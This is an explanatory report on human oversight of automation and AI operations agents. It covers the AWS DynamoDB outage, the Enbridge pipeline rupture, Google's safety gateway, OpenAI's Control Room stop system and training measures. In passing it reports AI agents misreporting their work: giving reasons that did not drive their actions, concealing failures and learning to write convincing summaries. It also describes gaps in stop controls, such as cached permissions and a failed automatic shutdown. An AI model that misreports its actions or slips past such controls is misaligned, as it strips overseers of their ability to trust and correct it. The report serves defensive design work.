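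Designers have looked for a middle level of automation that keeps people involved, an idea Endsley and Kaber tested in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). A meta-analysis found no safe middle level, since each increase in automation seemed to add some risk when the automation failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and behave in ways that nobody can deduce in advance. In addition, most of the 18 experiments used students. These are good reasons not to treat −0.34 as a forecast for a control room, but they don't make the opposite result more likely. Bainbridge's reasons for expecting a loss apply at least as strongly to complex systems as to simple ones.

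In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied how a person's state affects their recovery when automation fails. They had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether two would come too close (a conflict) and moved one if necessary. For the others, the automation moved the aircraft by itself. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, and no alarm sounded until the aircraft were already too close.

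When the automation missed a conflict, students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than students with the highlighting. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, but students with the highlighting more often intervened when there was no conflict.

The simulation paused every three minutes so the students could rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues compared each student's ratings before a missed conflict with that student's average. Overall, missed conflicts were linked to workload, fatigue and trust, but not to engagement.

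| One point above the student's own average | Likelihood of resolving a missed conflict |
|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower |
| Trust | 1.36 times higher |

These figures come from a logistic model, so they are best read as changes in odds. A student who normally resolved 80 per cent of the missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1) would resolve about 74 per cent when one point more tired than usual and 67 per cent when two points more tired.

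In the Berlin night experiment, by contrast, tired students checked the aid more carefully and made fewer errors. One likely reason is that an alarm marked every fault in Berlin, while the students in the air traffic study had to notice for themselves that the automation had missed something. The kind of fatigue also differed, since the air traffic students were tired from a session of several hours and the Berlin students had been awake all night.

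### Why more trust went with better recovery

Students did not miss more conflicts when their trust in the automation was higher than usual, as would be expected if trusting it meant looking at it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the students' trust was well calibrated, rising as they learned to predict what the automation would get right. A student who understood the highlighting could rely on it for most aircraft and focus on the ones it might miss.

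An engineer who knows how an agent tends to fail can better judge when to trust it. Palcuie knows that Claude mistakes a failed cache for a rise in demand, so he can be suspicious when it diagnoses a rise in demand and more confident in its other diagnoses. A colleague who knows only that the agent is usually right may report just as much trust in it but be much less ready to take over.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. In a 2022 study by the same team, in which the automation moved the aircraft by itself, students took over more slowly when their trust was higher than usual. When the researchers analysed the two groups from 2025 separately, higher trust helped and fatigue hurt in the group with highlighting, but neither showed an effect in the group with the same automation as in 2022. However, allowing for a difference between the groups did not improve the overall model, so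 the contrast may be due to chance.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because the researchers analysed trust and workload in separate models. A few quiet minutes could have made students more satisfied with the automation and also left them more attention for finding missed conflicts. In that case, the trust itself would not have helped them.

### Taking over from an agent that has already acted

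In the air traffic experiment, the automation failed by doing nothing, so the students faced the original problem. An engineer who takes over from an AI operations agent may find that the agent has already changed the system. She then has to distinguish the original fault from the agent's changes and their effects.

In another invented incident, a failing disk slows down the database behind a payment service at 03:02. The agent mistakes the slow payments for a rise in demand. At 03:06 it restarts the payment servers, which empties their caches of recent results, and at 03:10 it adds 40 more servers. Each new server opens connections to the database, which reaches its limit and starts to refuse them. The agent pages an engineer, who logs in at 03:20 and sees that the database is refusing connections.

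The agent's repair caused that symptom. If she removes the 40 servers, the database will accept connections again, but payments will still be slow because of the disk. They may even be slower than at 03:02, because the restarted servers have empty caches and pass requests to the database that they would previously have answered themselves. She can't undo the restarts. If the agent is still working on the incident, it may also detect the slow payments and add the servers again, and she could easily conclude that her own repair had failed.

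Each change an agent makes doubles the number of possible combinations, because the engineer could keep or reverse it. After six changes there are 64 combinations, and she cannot try them all on a live service. Hochstein fears that this sort of situation will become common.

Ordinary automation can fail in a similar way. In a June 2026 article for his firm, Great Circle, incident management consultant Brent Chapman describes an autoscaler that starts so many servers that they overwhelm the database, time out before they are ready, and try again. The engineers who respond need to understand how the system scales, which nobody has had to think about since the autoscaler took over.

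A good handover can help. Google's AI Operator provides its investigation history and lets the person comment on each step or direct its attention elsewhere. This partly addresses Reed's argument that people can't ask automation what it is paying attention to, or redirect it, the way they could with a colleague.

The history is only useful if it is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. The engineer therefore needs a record of the agent's changes that does not come from the agent itself. Google requires each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's, and records every action under that identity in a permanent log. With such a log, the engineer in the example could list everything the agent had changed since 03:02 without relying on the agent's summary.

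She might prefer to return the whole service to its last good version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this is becoming riskier as AI speeds up development, because rolling back dozens of changes may also remove a security patch or an important bug fix. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature or having AI quickly write a repair. Switching off a feature is easier to check than an AI-written repair. The team in Reed's story deployed AI-written code in a language it didn't know and then had a second incident.

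Google's safety gateway also checks for other actions in progress before it carries out a mitigation. This should prevent some conflicts between agents, or between an agent and a person, but only if the result of the check is still true when the mitigation takes effect.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check helped cause a large outage in the Northern Virginia region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific time). The automation that failed followed fixed rules. AWS describes the outage in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

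DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied them. The copies worked independently so that one could fail without stopping the others.

The failure required an unlucky sequence:

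1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main regional address, overwriting the newer one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
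5. The clean-up process deleted that old plan, which was now the active one, and DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer led anywhere.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers identified DNS as the cause at 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m., they had applied temporary mitigations that restored some internal connections and repaired tools they needed for the recovery. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes.

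The first repair, which restored DNS, took 2 hours and 37 minutes. The disruption continued for almost 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m., because other automated systems had developed problems that restoring DNS did not fix.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that holds a temporary lease on each physical machine. The program renews these leases through checks that depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the outage began. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that requests timed out before they were complete. The program put them back in the queue and made no progress, which engineers call congestive collapse.

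AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this failure. Engineers tried several mitigations, taking care not to make things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines running the program, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back in place by 5:28 a.m.

The delay had also created a backlog of network settings for new virtual servers, which left many of them without a working connection when they started. Automated health checks on AWS's load balancers then alternated between failing and passing, even where the equipment was healthy, so the load balancers kept removing capacity and putting it back. This overloaded the health-check system and triggered automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service.

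Monitoring detected this problem at 6:52 a.m., more than four hours after engineers had restored the DNS records. At 9:36 a.m. they disabled the automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. Some customers' data warehouses, which store data for analysis, stayed unavailable until the following morning because automation had tried to replace the machines they ran on while EC2 could not start new ones.

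An engineer who joined at seven in the morning would have seen healthy load balancers failing their checks. To understand why, she would have had to trace the problem back through the missing network settings, the backlog and the expired leases to a DNS fault that had already been repaired, so further work on DNS would not have helped.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race between them. AWS regards this as temporary because DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and it considers automation crucial for keeping them up to date. The summary shows that people had to work out a recovery that neither the automation nor the written procedures covered. It doesn't indicate that the engineers' skills had declined, or describe what they knew or found confusing.

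### Should engineers keep their manual skills?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues think that Google's engineers should shift from responding to incidents by hand to designing the limits within which AI agents act, curating the data for testing them and governing their behaviour. They write that trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills" is counterproductive as AI takes over routine mitigation. Their main reason is the volume of code changes, which some organisations hope to quadruple with AI. Google wants to support that growth without a matching rise in the cost of operations.

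Google's figures show that its engineers mitigate incidents faster with its AI tools, but not how well they would manage without them. A loss of skill would not appear in the figures as long as the tools kept working. Google still needs people who can diagnose faults, because AI Operator passes them the incidents it can't solve.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, a person needs to understand the situation, think critically and know the work. People maintain these abilities by looking for evidence, considering alternatives and solving problems, and they do these things less often when an agent does them instead. The more the agent can do, the less prepared they are for the rare case in which it needs their help.

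The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If overseers who have lost their skills approve whatever sounds convincing, an agent could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks permission for actions in a plan that is already under way. They recommend that overseers regularly do their underlying work without AI.

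Their evidence for lost skill comes from several fields, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that evidence initial, and it has little to do with repairing a database. The out-of-the-loop experiments are more relevant, but most last a few hours, which is long enough to show that people lose track of a situation but too short to show that a skill fades over months or years.

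Reed and Chapman argue from experience. Reed worries that junior engineers will consult the AI instead of building their own understanding of the system, and then won't be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Chapman says engineers used to learn how their systems behaved as a side effect of deploying, tuning and troubleshooting them. If AI does that work for six months, their knowledge may be six months out of date when an incident begins, even if nobody uses AI in the response. He points out that airlines require frequent training to keep up skills that pilots don't use on routine flights.

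Chapman's explanation is plausible, but he gives no measurements, and he sells advice on incident management. Google also has an interest, since it built the tools it recommends. Neither compares how well engineers work unaided before and after months of using an agent.

Some operators have kept up their manual skills without being asked. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical.

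The disagreement is partly about what counts as a manual skill. Google has a good case for no longer practising actions that software performs faster and more safely, such as moving traffic away from a failing data centre. But engineers still need to know how the system responds to such actions, both to take over and to design sensible limits for an agent. An engineer who has never seen health checks remove healthy servers may not think to limit how many servers the checks can remove.

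Bainbridge offered a way to decide how much manual skill operators need. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, automation should do it. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will be fast enough. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Operators need to keep their manual skills for processes that they must stabilise while running and have enough time to stabilise.

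The failed lease system at AWS was a process of this kind. Engineers found a way to revive it during the night, and AWS then announced tests of the recovery process and better limits on incoming work. Google wants its engineers to design such safeguards, but at AWS the safeguards followed from a repair that engineers had first worked out themselves.

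## What must a stop control do to work in time?

A stop control lets a person interrupt running automation. It has to take effect before the harm is done, leave the system in a usable state and keep the automation from starting again. It also has to work during an outage, when other tools may be down. The EU's AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state, which is usually harder to provide than a stop button.

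### Five kinds of override

Engineers use the word "stop" for several different actions, each with its own gap.

| Override | What it does | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a proposal | Keeps a change from starting | Affect a change that is already running |
| Pause | Holds running changes where they are | Make a half-finished change consistent |
| Block new actions | Keeps the agent from starting anything else | Stop what it has already started |
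| Withdraw permissions | Makes the agent's later requests fail | Recall commands that other systems have accepted |
| Reverse | Restores an earlier state | Recover erased data or take back a payment |

Suppose an agent starts moving an online shop's customer records to a new database at 03:00, in 20 batches of two minutes each. At 03:17, halfway through the ninth batch, the on-call engineer sees that orders are failing. She can no longer reject the move. If she pauses it, the records stay split between two databases, and the shop's software may be unable to tell which one holds a given customer's records. If she withdraws the agent's permissions, the records also stay split, and the agent can't clean up. If she reverses the move, she may lose changes customers have made in the new database since 03:00.

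Designers can avoid the worst of this by making each batch succeed completely or not at all, and by pausing only between batches. The shop's software must also be able to read from both databases. The pause then starts later, after a minute on average and two at most. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but slow the whole move.

Nobody can take back a sent email or recover an erased backup. A delay can make some of these actions reversible. If the delete command hides a backup at first and erases it a week later, an engineer who arrives 24 minutes after the deletion began can still restore everything. But the disk stays full for that week, and the agent was deleting backups to free space.

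Other software can also undo a stop. Many services run a controller, a program that compares the system with a stored description of how it should look and corrects any difference. If an engineer shuts down three faulty servers, the controller replaces them with three more running the same faulty version. She has to change the description or pause the controller first. Similarly, blocking one AI agent achieves little if a second agent responds to the same alert, so a block should cover the action as well as the agent.

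Finally, the stop control may depend on the system that has failed. A stop button on an internal web page is useless if the page needs a login service that is down. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to repair some of their own tools during the recovery.

### Google's safety gateway

Google's AI Operator can't change the running service directly. It has to send each request through a gateway called Actus, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe. For example, at 03:10 the agent might request to drain a cell, which means taking a group of servers out of use by sending their traffic elsewhere.

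1. The agent picks the drain from a list of permitted tools. People maintain the list, and the gateway filters it for the situation. The agent can't run a script of its own.
2. The gateway fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It performs a dry run, which predicts the result of the plan and how much of the service it would affect, without changing anything.
4. It checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't clash with another action in progress.
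5. It assesses the risk. Google's risk assessments take account of releases under way, other incidents, the time of day and how much more failure the service can afford in the current period. Draining a cell might be safe at most times but dangerous when regional traffic is at its peak.
6. If the risk is high or the system looks abnormal, the gateway downgrades the request from L3, where the agent acts alone, to L2, where a person must approve.
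7. After the action, it keeps checking whether the mitigation has worked.

The tools behind the gateway enforce their own limits. Before a drain, for example, software checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity and limits how many drains can happen at once. These limits apply to people as well as agents, so they also protect the service from mistakes by an engineer who has just woken up.

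The incident check stops an agent from acting when nothing is wrong, but an agent that has misdiagnosed a real incident will still pass it. The dry run can show that a drain is harmless without showing that it will help.

In an emergency, Google's engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permissions across the whole fleet.

| Part of the gateway | Needs an alert person at the time? |
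|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | No, people decide it in advance |
| Dry run | Only if a person has to judge the result |
| Incident and conflict checks | No |
| Risk assessment | No |
| Downgrade to L2 | Yes, to approve or reject the action |
| Red Button | Yes, to notice the problem and decide to press it |

Most of the gateway therefore works equally well at any hour, because people made the difficult decisions in advance. The exception is the downgrade, which relies on a person when the software has found a reason for doubt, and at 03:10 that person may be asleep. The risk factors that Papapanagiotou and colleagues list describe the service, not the reviewer. Traffic is often low at night, so a drain may get a better risk score when the engineer is least able to correct a mistake.

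The only part of using the Red Button that takes skill is deciding to press it. If agents are repairing 30 other incidents that each cost $200 a minute, a ten-minute pause across the fleet costs up to $60,000. An engineer who suspects a single agent may reasonably hesitate, so she also needs a button that pauses only one agent or one service. Withdrawing L3 permissions means that people must approve every minor repair that the agents would have made alone, and the requests arrive during a large outage, when people have the least time to read them.

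### What should happen if nobody answers?

Suppose an agent has a repair ready and has paged the on-call engineer, who hasn't answered in ten minutes. The system can carry out the repair, wait for a person, or take a reversible holding step, such as sending some customers to a second data centre. The best choice depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much a mistake would do.

Let *T* be the number of minutes until a backup colleague can take over, and *c* the cost of the outage per minute. Let *q* be the chance that the repair is wrong, and *L* the extra loss if it is. The holding step costs *k* and removes a share *s* of the outage's cost. For simplicity, assume that a right repair ends the outage at once, that a wrong one leaves it running until the colleague arrives, and that the colleague then fixes it. The expected losses from now on are:

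- acting: *q* × (*L* + *cT*)
- waiting: *cT*
- holding: *k* + (1 − *s*) × *cT*

Acting is better than waiting when *q* × *L* < (1 − *q*) × *cT*. Holding is better than waiting when *k* < *s* × *cT*, and better than acting when

*k* + (1 − *s*) × *cT* < *q* × (*L* + *cT*).

In the table, the colleague is 30 minutes away and the repair has a 13 per cent chance of being wrong, which is the error rate of the best benchmark diagnoses. The holding step costs $2,000 and removes 60 per cent of the outage's cost. All the money figures are invented.

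| Proposed repair | Outage cost per minute | Extra loss if wrong | Act | Wait | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stuck server | $800 | $20,000 | **$5,720** | $24,000 | $11,600 |
| Switch the main database to its standby | $800 | $500,000 | $68,120 | $24,000 | **$11,600** |
| The same switch, for a minor slowdown | $50 | $500,000 | $65,195 | **$1,500** | $2,600 |

The agent should restart the server without waiting, because a mistake would do little harm. It should hold before switching the database, because both delay and a mistake would do serious harm. For the minor slowdown, it should wait, because even the holding step would do more harm than it prevents.

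At $800 a minute, acting is the best default only if a wrong repair would add less than about $65,000. If the agent is wrong 30 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of novel incidents, that limit falls to about $15,000, and the agent should no longer restart the server by itself. The limit rises when the colleague is further away, but holding is still better than switching the database unless the colleague is nearly five hours away.

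These sums treat the engineer's silence as unrelated to the incident, which isn't always true. A network fault can cause an outage, keep the page from reaching her, and deprive the agent of data it needs for its diagnosis. Her silence is then associated with a higher *q*, which is a reason to hold. The holding step must also be safe even if the diagnosis is wrong. If it could overload the second data centre, *k* should include the expected loss from that.

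When the automation may be causing the harm, pausing it is often the best interim step if the process can safely stop. A pipeline usually can, and its operator may have a rule that requires a shutdown whenever doubt lasts too long.

### The Enbridge pipeline rupture of 2010

Enbridge, a Canadian company, allowed its control-room operators to run a pipeline for at most ten minutes with abnormal readings or with column separation, a bubble of vapour that interrupts the oil in the pipe. If the problem remained, they had to shut the line down. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how operators pumped oil into a broken pipe for an hour and a half despite this rule.

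The Line 6B pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time on 25 July 2010, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Alarms appeared in the control room in Edmonton, including one from software that compares how much oil enters the line with how much leaves it. The analyst responsible for that software blamed column separation. The alarm soon cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operator stopped worrying. The night operator later told investigators that nobody had told him about the alarms when he took over.

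The operator started the line at 4:04 a.m. (2:04 a.m. in Edmonton). The leak alarm returned within eight minutes, and a second analyst also blamed column separation. By 4:24, the operator had told a shift lead that the line had been running for ten minutes with almost no pressure beyond Marshall. The shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping.

Another operator then pointed to a draft procedure that allowed more time. Staff would estimate how long the line needed to fill, and the ten minutes would begin only after that. A second shift lead estimated that filling would take 20 minutes. The operator started more pumps and told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking." They shut the line down at 5:03. Oil had been entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons.

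At 6:35, the first shift lead phoned the supervisor on call. The analyst told them the alarm was false, because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor said they could treat the alarms as a leak or as column separation, and advised them to "do it over again". At 7:20, the operator started the line again and ran it for 32 minutes, with the same result. Later that morning, a regional manager agreed to a third start. He doubted there was a leak because nobody had phoned to report one. Residents had been reporting a smell to 911 since 9:25 the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge.

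At 11:17, before a third start, a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the rupture a minute later. About 843,000 gallons had escaped, and Enbridge had pumped 81 per cent of it into the broken line during the two restarts. If the staff had stopped the pumps at 4:24 and left the line shut, they would have pumped for 20 minutes instead of 91, which at a steady flow would have kept about 530,000 gallons out of the wetland and river.

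The rule required a shutdown even if the cause was column separation, so it did not depend on anybody identifying a leak. It still failed, because the staff extended the limit using an estimate of how long the line would take to fill, which assumed that the pipe was intact. The analyst similarly dismissed the leak alarm because of column separation, although the alarm was evidence that the cause might be something else. Once the staff had accepted column separation as the explanation, they discounted the readings that could have disproved it.

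The explanation had some basis, since a pump station upstream was out of service for an inspection and so the operator expected a difficult start. But even a small chance of a leak was reason enough to leave the line shut. Enbridge put the clean-up and response at about $767 million and its lost revenue from the accident at $13.2 million, with the line out of service until September. If the clean-up cost was proportional to the oil released, the restarts accounted for about $620 million of it. Even if leaving the line shut would have cost the full $13.2 million, restarting it was worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was below about 2 per cent, and the operator who said "one of the two" evidently thought it was higher.

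According to an NTSB passage quoted by the Canadian news site The Tyee (2012), Enbridge adopted the limit after a rupture in Minnesota in March 1991, when its staff also misread the alarms. The Tyee adds that the regional manager who agreed to the third start knew this history. If people may suspend a rule whenever they have a convincing explanation, the rule gives little protection when that explanation is wrong, even if they know why the rule exists.

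A stricter design would have stopped the pumps automatically after ten minutes. To extend the time or restart the line, staff would have needed evidence that did not depend on assuming column separation, such as a report from someone who had inspected the pipe. This rule would sometimes keep a sound pipeline shut down for hours. An inspection was possible in this case. A shift lead asked the regional manager that morning whether to send someone to walk the line, and he replied that he wouldn't think so.

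OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a comparable rule that the company introduced for its research that year. When monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But people still have to carry out the pause and decide what counts as conclusive, and they can be confident and wrong, as Enbridge's analyst was.

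### How long stopping takes

OpenAI has published one of the few precise stopping times for an AI system. According to its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026, a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which is named after the system, specifies that the 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene.

A job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after OpenAI's Control Room marks it as stopped, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. To save time, the software temporarily stores the results of these checks, so a stopped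 job can continue on an old permission. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate.

Cutting off a model's output prevents it from choosing further steps but doesn't necessarily stop a step already under way. If an agent has instructed a database to delete a million records, the database can keep deleting them after the agent is stopped. An operations agent therefore needs a second stop at the tools it uses, where Google put its gateway. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the Red Button's pause as instant but give no measured time.

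If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room recovers. This is called failing closed, and it suits research, where a stopped job mostly loses time. It could be harmful when an agent is repairing a live service, because a network fault might disable both the service and the control, stopping the agent halfway through the repair. For operations, it would be better to refuse new changes but let software outside the agent complete or undo the current one.

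A fast stop saves little time if detection and decision are slow. In the earlier 24-minute example of an agent deleting backups, cutting the last step from two minutes to 35 seconds would still leave more than 22 minutes. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and to allow people up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the 35-second stop would account for only about 1 per cent of the total. Control Room can avoid much of this delay because the monitoring system can pause a job automatically when the risk is high enough.

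An automatic stop also has to work when something triggers it. At OpenAI in September 2026, monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Enbridge, by contrast, took more than 17 hours to decide to close the valves, which then worked almost at once.

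## Which measures improve oversight at night, and how can it be tested?

Letting people see the automation fail during training has the best experimental support. Forming a judgment before seeing the machine's output helps in many experiments but not all. Adding a second reviewer may not help unless each reviewer expects feedback on their own checking. The evidence for better rotas, fewer pages and rest after a night call is less direct, because it comes from sleep experiments on individuals, not comparisons of teams. Most of the experiments on checking used students, and they did not test people who had just woken up.

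### Training in which the aid fails on purpose

One wrong diagnosis early in a session on the Berlin life-support simulator made students much less likely to follow a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010), an earlier paper on the same 88 students, reports that the students' more thorough checks did not take significantly longer.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) that the kind of failure matters. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, on a version of the simulator in which the aid both raises the alarm and diagnoses the fault. They warned everyone that the aid could fail. During training, it silently missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the others. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth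 faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned failed to notice before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen misses in training. The students who had seen misses had also been looking at the readings more often while nothing was wrong, about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the others. By the thirteenth fault, the failure rates were almost the same, at 22 per cent for the warning-only group and 18 per cent for the other, because the warning-only group had learned from the aid's miss at the tenth.

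The training did not help students reject wrong diagnoses. In both groups, about three-quarters followed the last wrong one. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the result was the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but when the aid was silent, they looked at the readings no more often.

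People evidently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. An AI operations agent may decide whom to page, diagnose the cause and carry out a repair, so an engineer needs to see it fail at all three. A team that practises only on wrong diagnoses will be no better prepared for the agent failing to page anyone.

This training took only three 20-minute practice runs on a simulator. For a software team, most of the work is in building realistic failures. The percentages come from groups of only about ten students, tested straight after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until an engineer's next night on call.

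Explaining the problem to people costs even less, and Skitka's NASA report *Automation* found that it works for one kind of error. In a simple flight simulation, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their instruments were always right. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how errors of omission and commission come about.

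| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference, and none of the training reduced errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. Students who had heard the explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, which is compatible with the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review that training cannot prevent automation bias.

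### Forming a view before reading the agent's

In the alien-medicine puzzles, people under time pressure copied fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had to answer first, but they took somewhat longer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept advice. According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do.

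*AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence using an AI's recommendations. Three kinds of cognitive forcing all failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The review also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out.

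A short pause may be enough to improve oversight by people who already trust the machine highly. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants who rated their trust above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before they could decide. They relied on it less when it was wrong, and their decisions improved. Ten seconds is a trivial delay in most outages, but the system needs a measure of the person's trust, and an engineer who has just been woken won't want to give a rating.

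An operations team could have the ticket show the graphs and recent changes first, then ask the engineer to type one line about the likely cause before revealing the agent's conclusion. Each minute this takes costs $800, so it makes sense before a database migration but not before a restart. This step won't help an engineer who knows too little about the system to form a view. It could also make her cling to a bad first guess, especially if she is in a hurry.

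A better display of an agent's work does not necessarily help people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Added confidence without better accuracy is risky at night, when tired people already tend to be too sure of their mistakes.

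People may also run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for diagnostic evidence. A check is diagnostic if an error by the agent would change the result. In the invented incident at the online shop, confirming that the release went out at 02:40 would have been a generic check, because the result would have been the same whatever the cause. Comparing that time with the start of the errors was diagnostic. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompting reviewers at high-stakes moments with questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" They report no test of this, but it at least directs people towards diagnostic checks.

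### Second reviewers and accountability

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses. If each catches 70 per cent of errors and they work independently, together they should catch 91 per cent, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent. However, reviewers who know about each other are rarely independent.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all of them students, monitor an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other tasks. Some believed they shared the monitoring with the person at the next desk, and that only the pair's joint result counted. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the automation's 144 decisions, while people in pairs checked 85 each. Together, a pair covered 125 decisions, counting each one that at least one member checked, which was not significantly better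 than one person alone. If each member had checked as many decisions as a person working alone, independently of the other, the pair would have covered about 137.

Individual feedback can prevent social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people in pairs who expected only a team result found 25 per cent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did. Skitka's pairs had no such feedback and made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

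In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, two people inspecting images one after the other found more targets than one person alone, whether or not the second could see the first one's marks. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 in pairs, searching for rare targets as radiologists do with mammograms. When the marks were hidden, neither inspector reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching but also raised fewer false alarms.

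For an irreversible action at night, this suggests that the second engineer should look at the evidence before learning what the first decided. Ideally, she should also be somewhere it is daytime. Two engineers who have both just woken up and read the same agent's summary are likely to make the same mistake. Cymek also cites hospital interviews suggesting that staff neglect double checks under time pressure and defer to senior colleagues.

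By the earlier time budget, a second engineer needs 17 minutes to answer the page, log in and understand the incident. At $800 a minute, that delay costs $13,600. Suppose that 10 per cent of proposals for a certain irreversible action are wrong, the first engineer misses 30 per cent of those, and the second catches 70 per cent of what the first missed. The second check then prevents a loss in 2.1 per cent of cases. On average, it is worth $10,500 if the loss would be $500,000, which is less than the delay costs, but $105,000 if the loss would be $5 million. A rule that requires a second engineer for every risky change would therefore often do more harm than good during an outage. The delay costs much less once a mitigation is in place.

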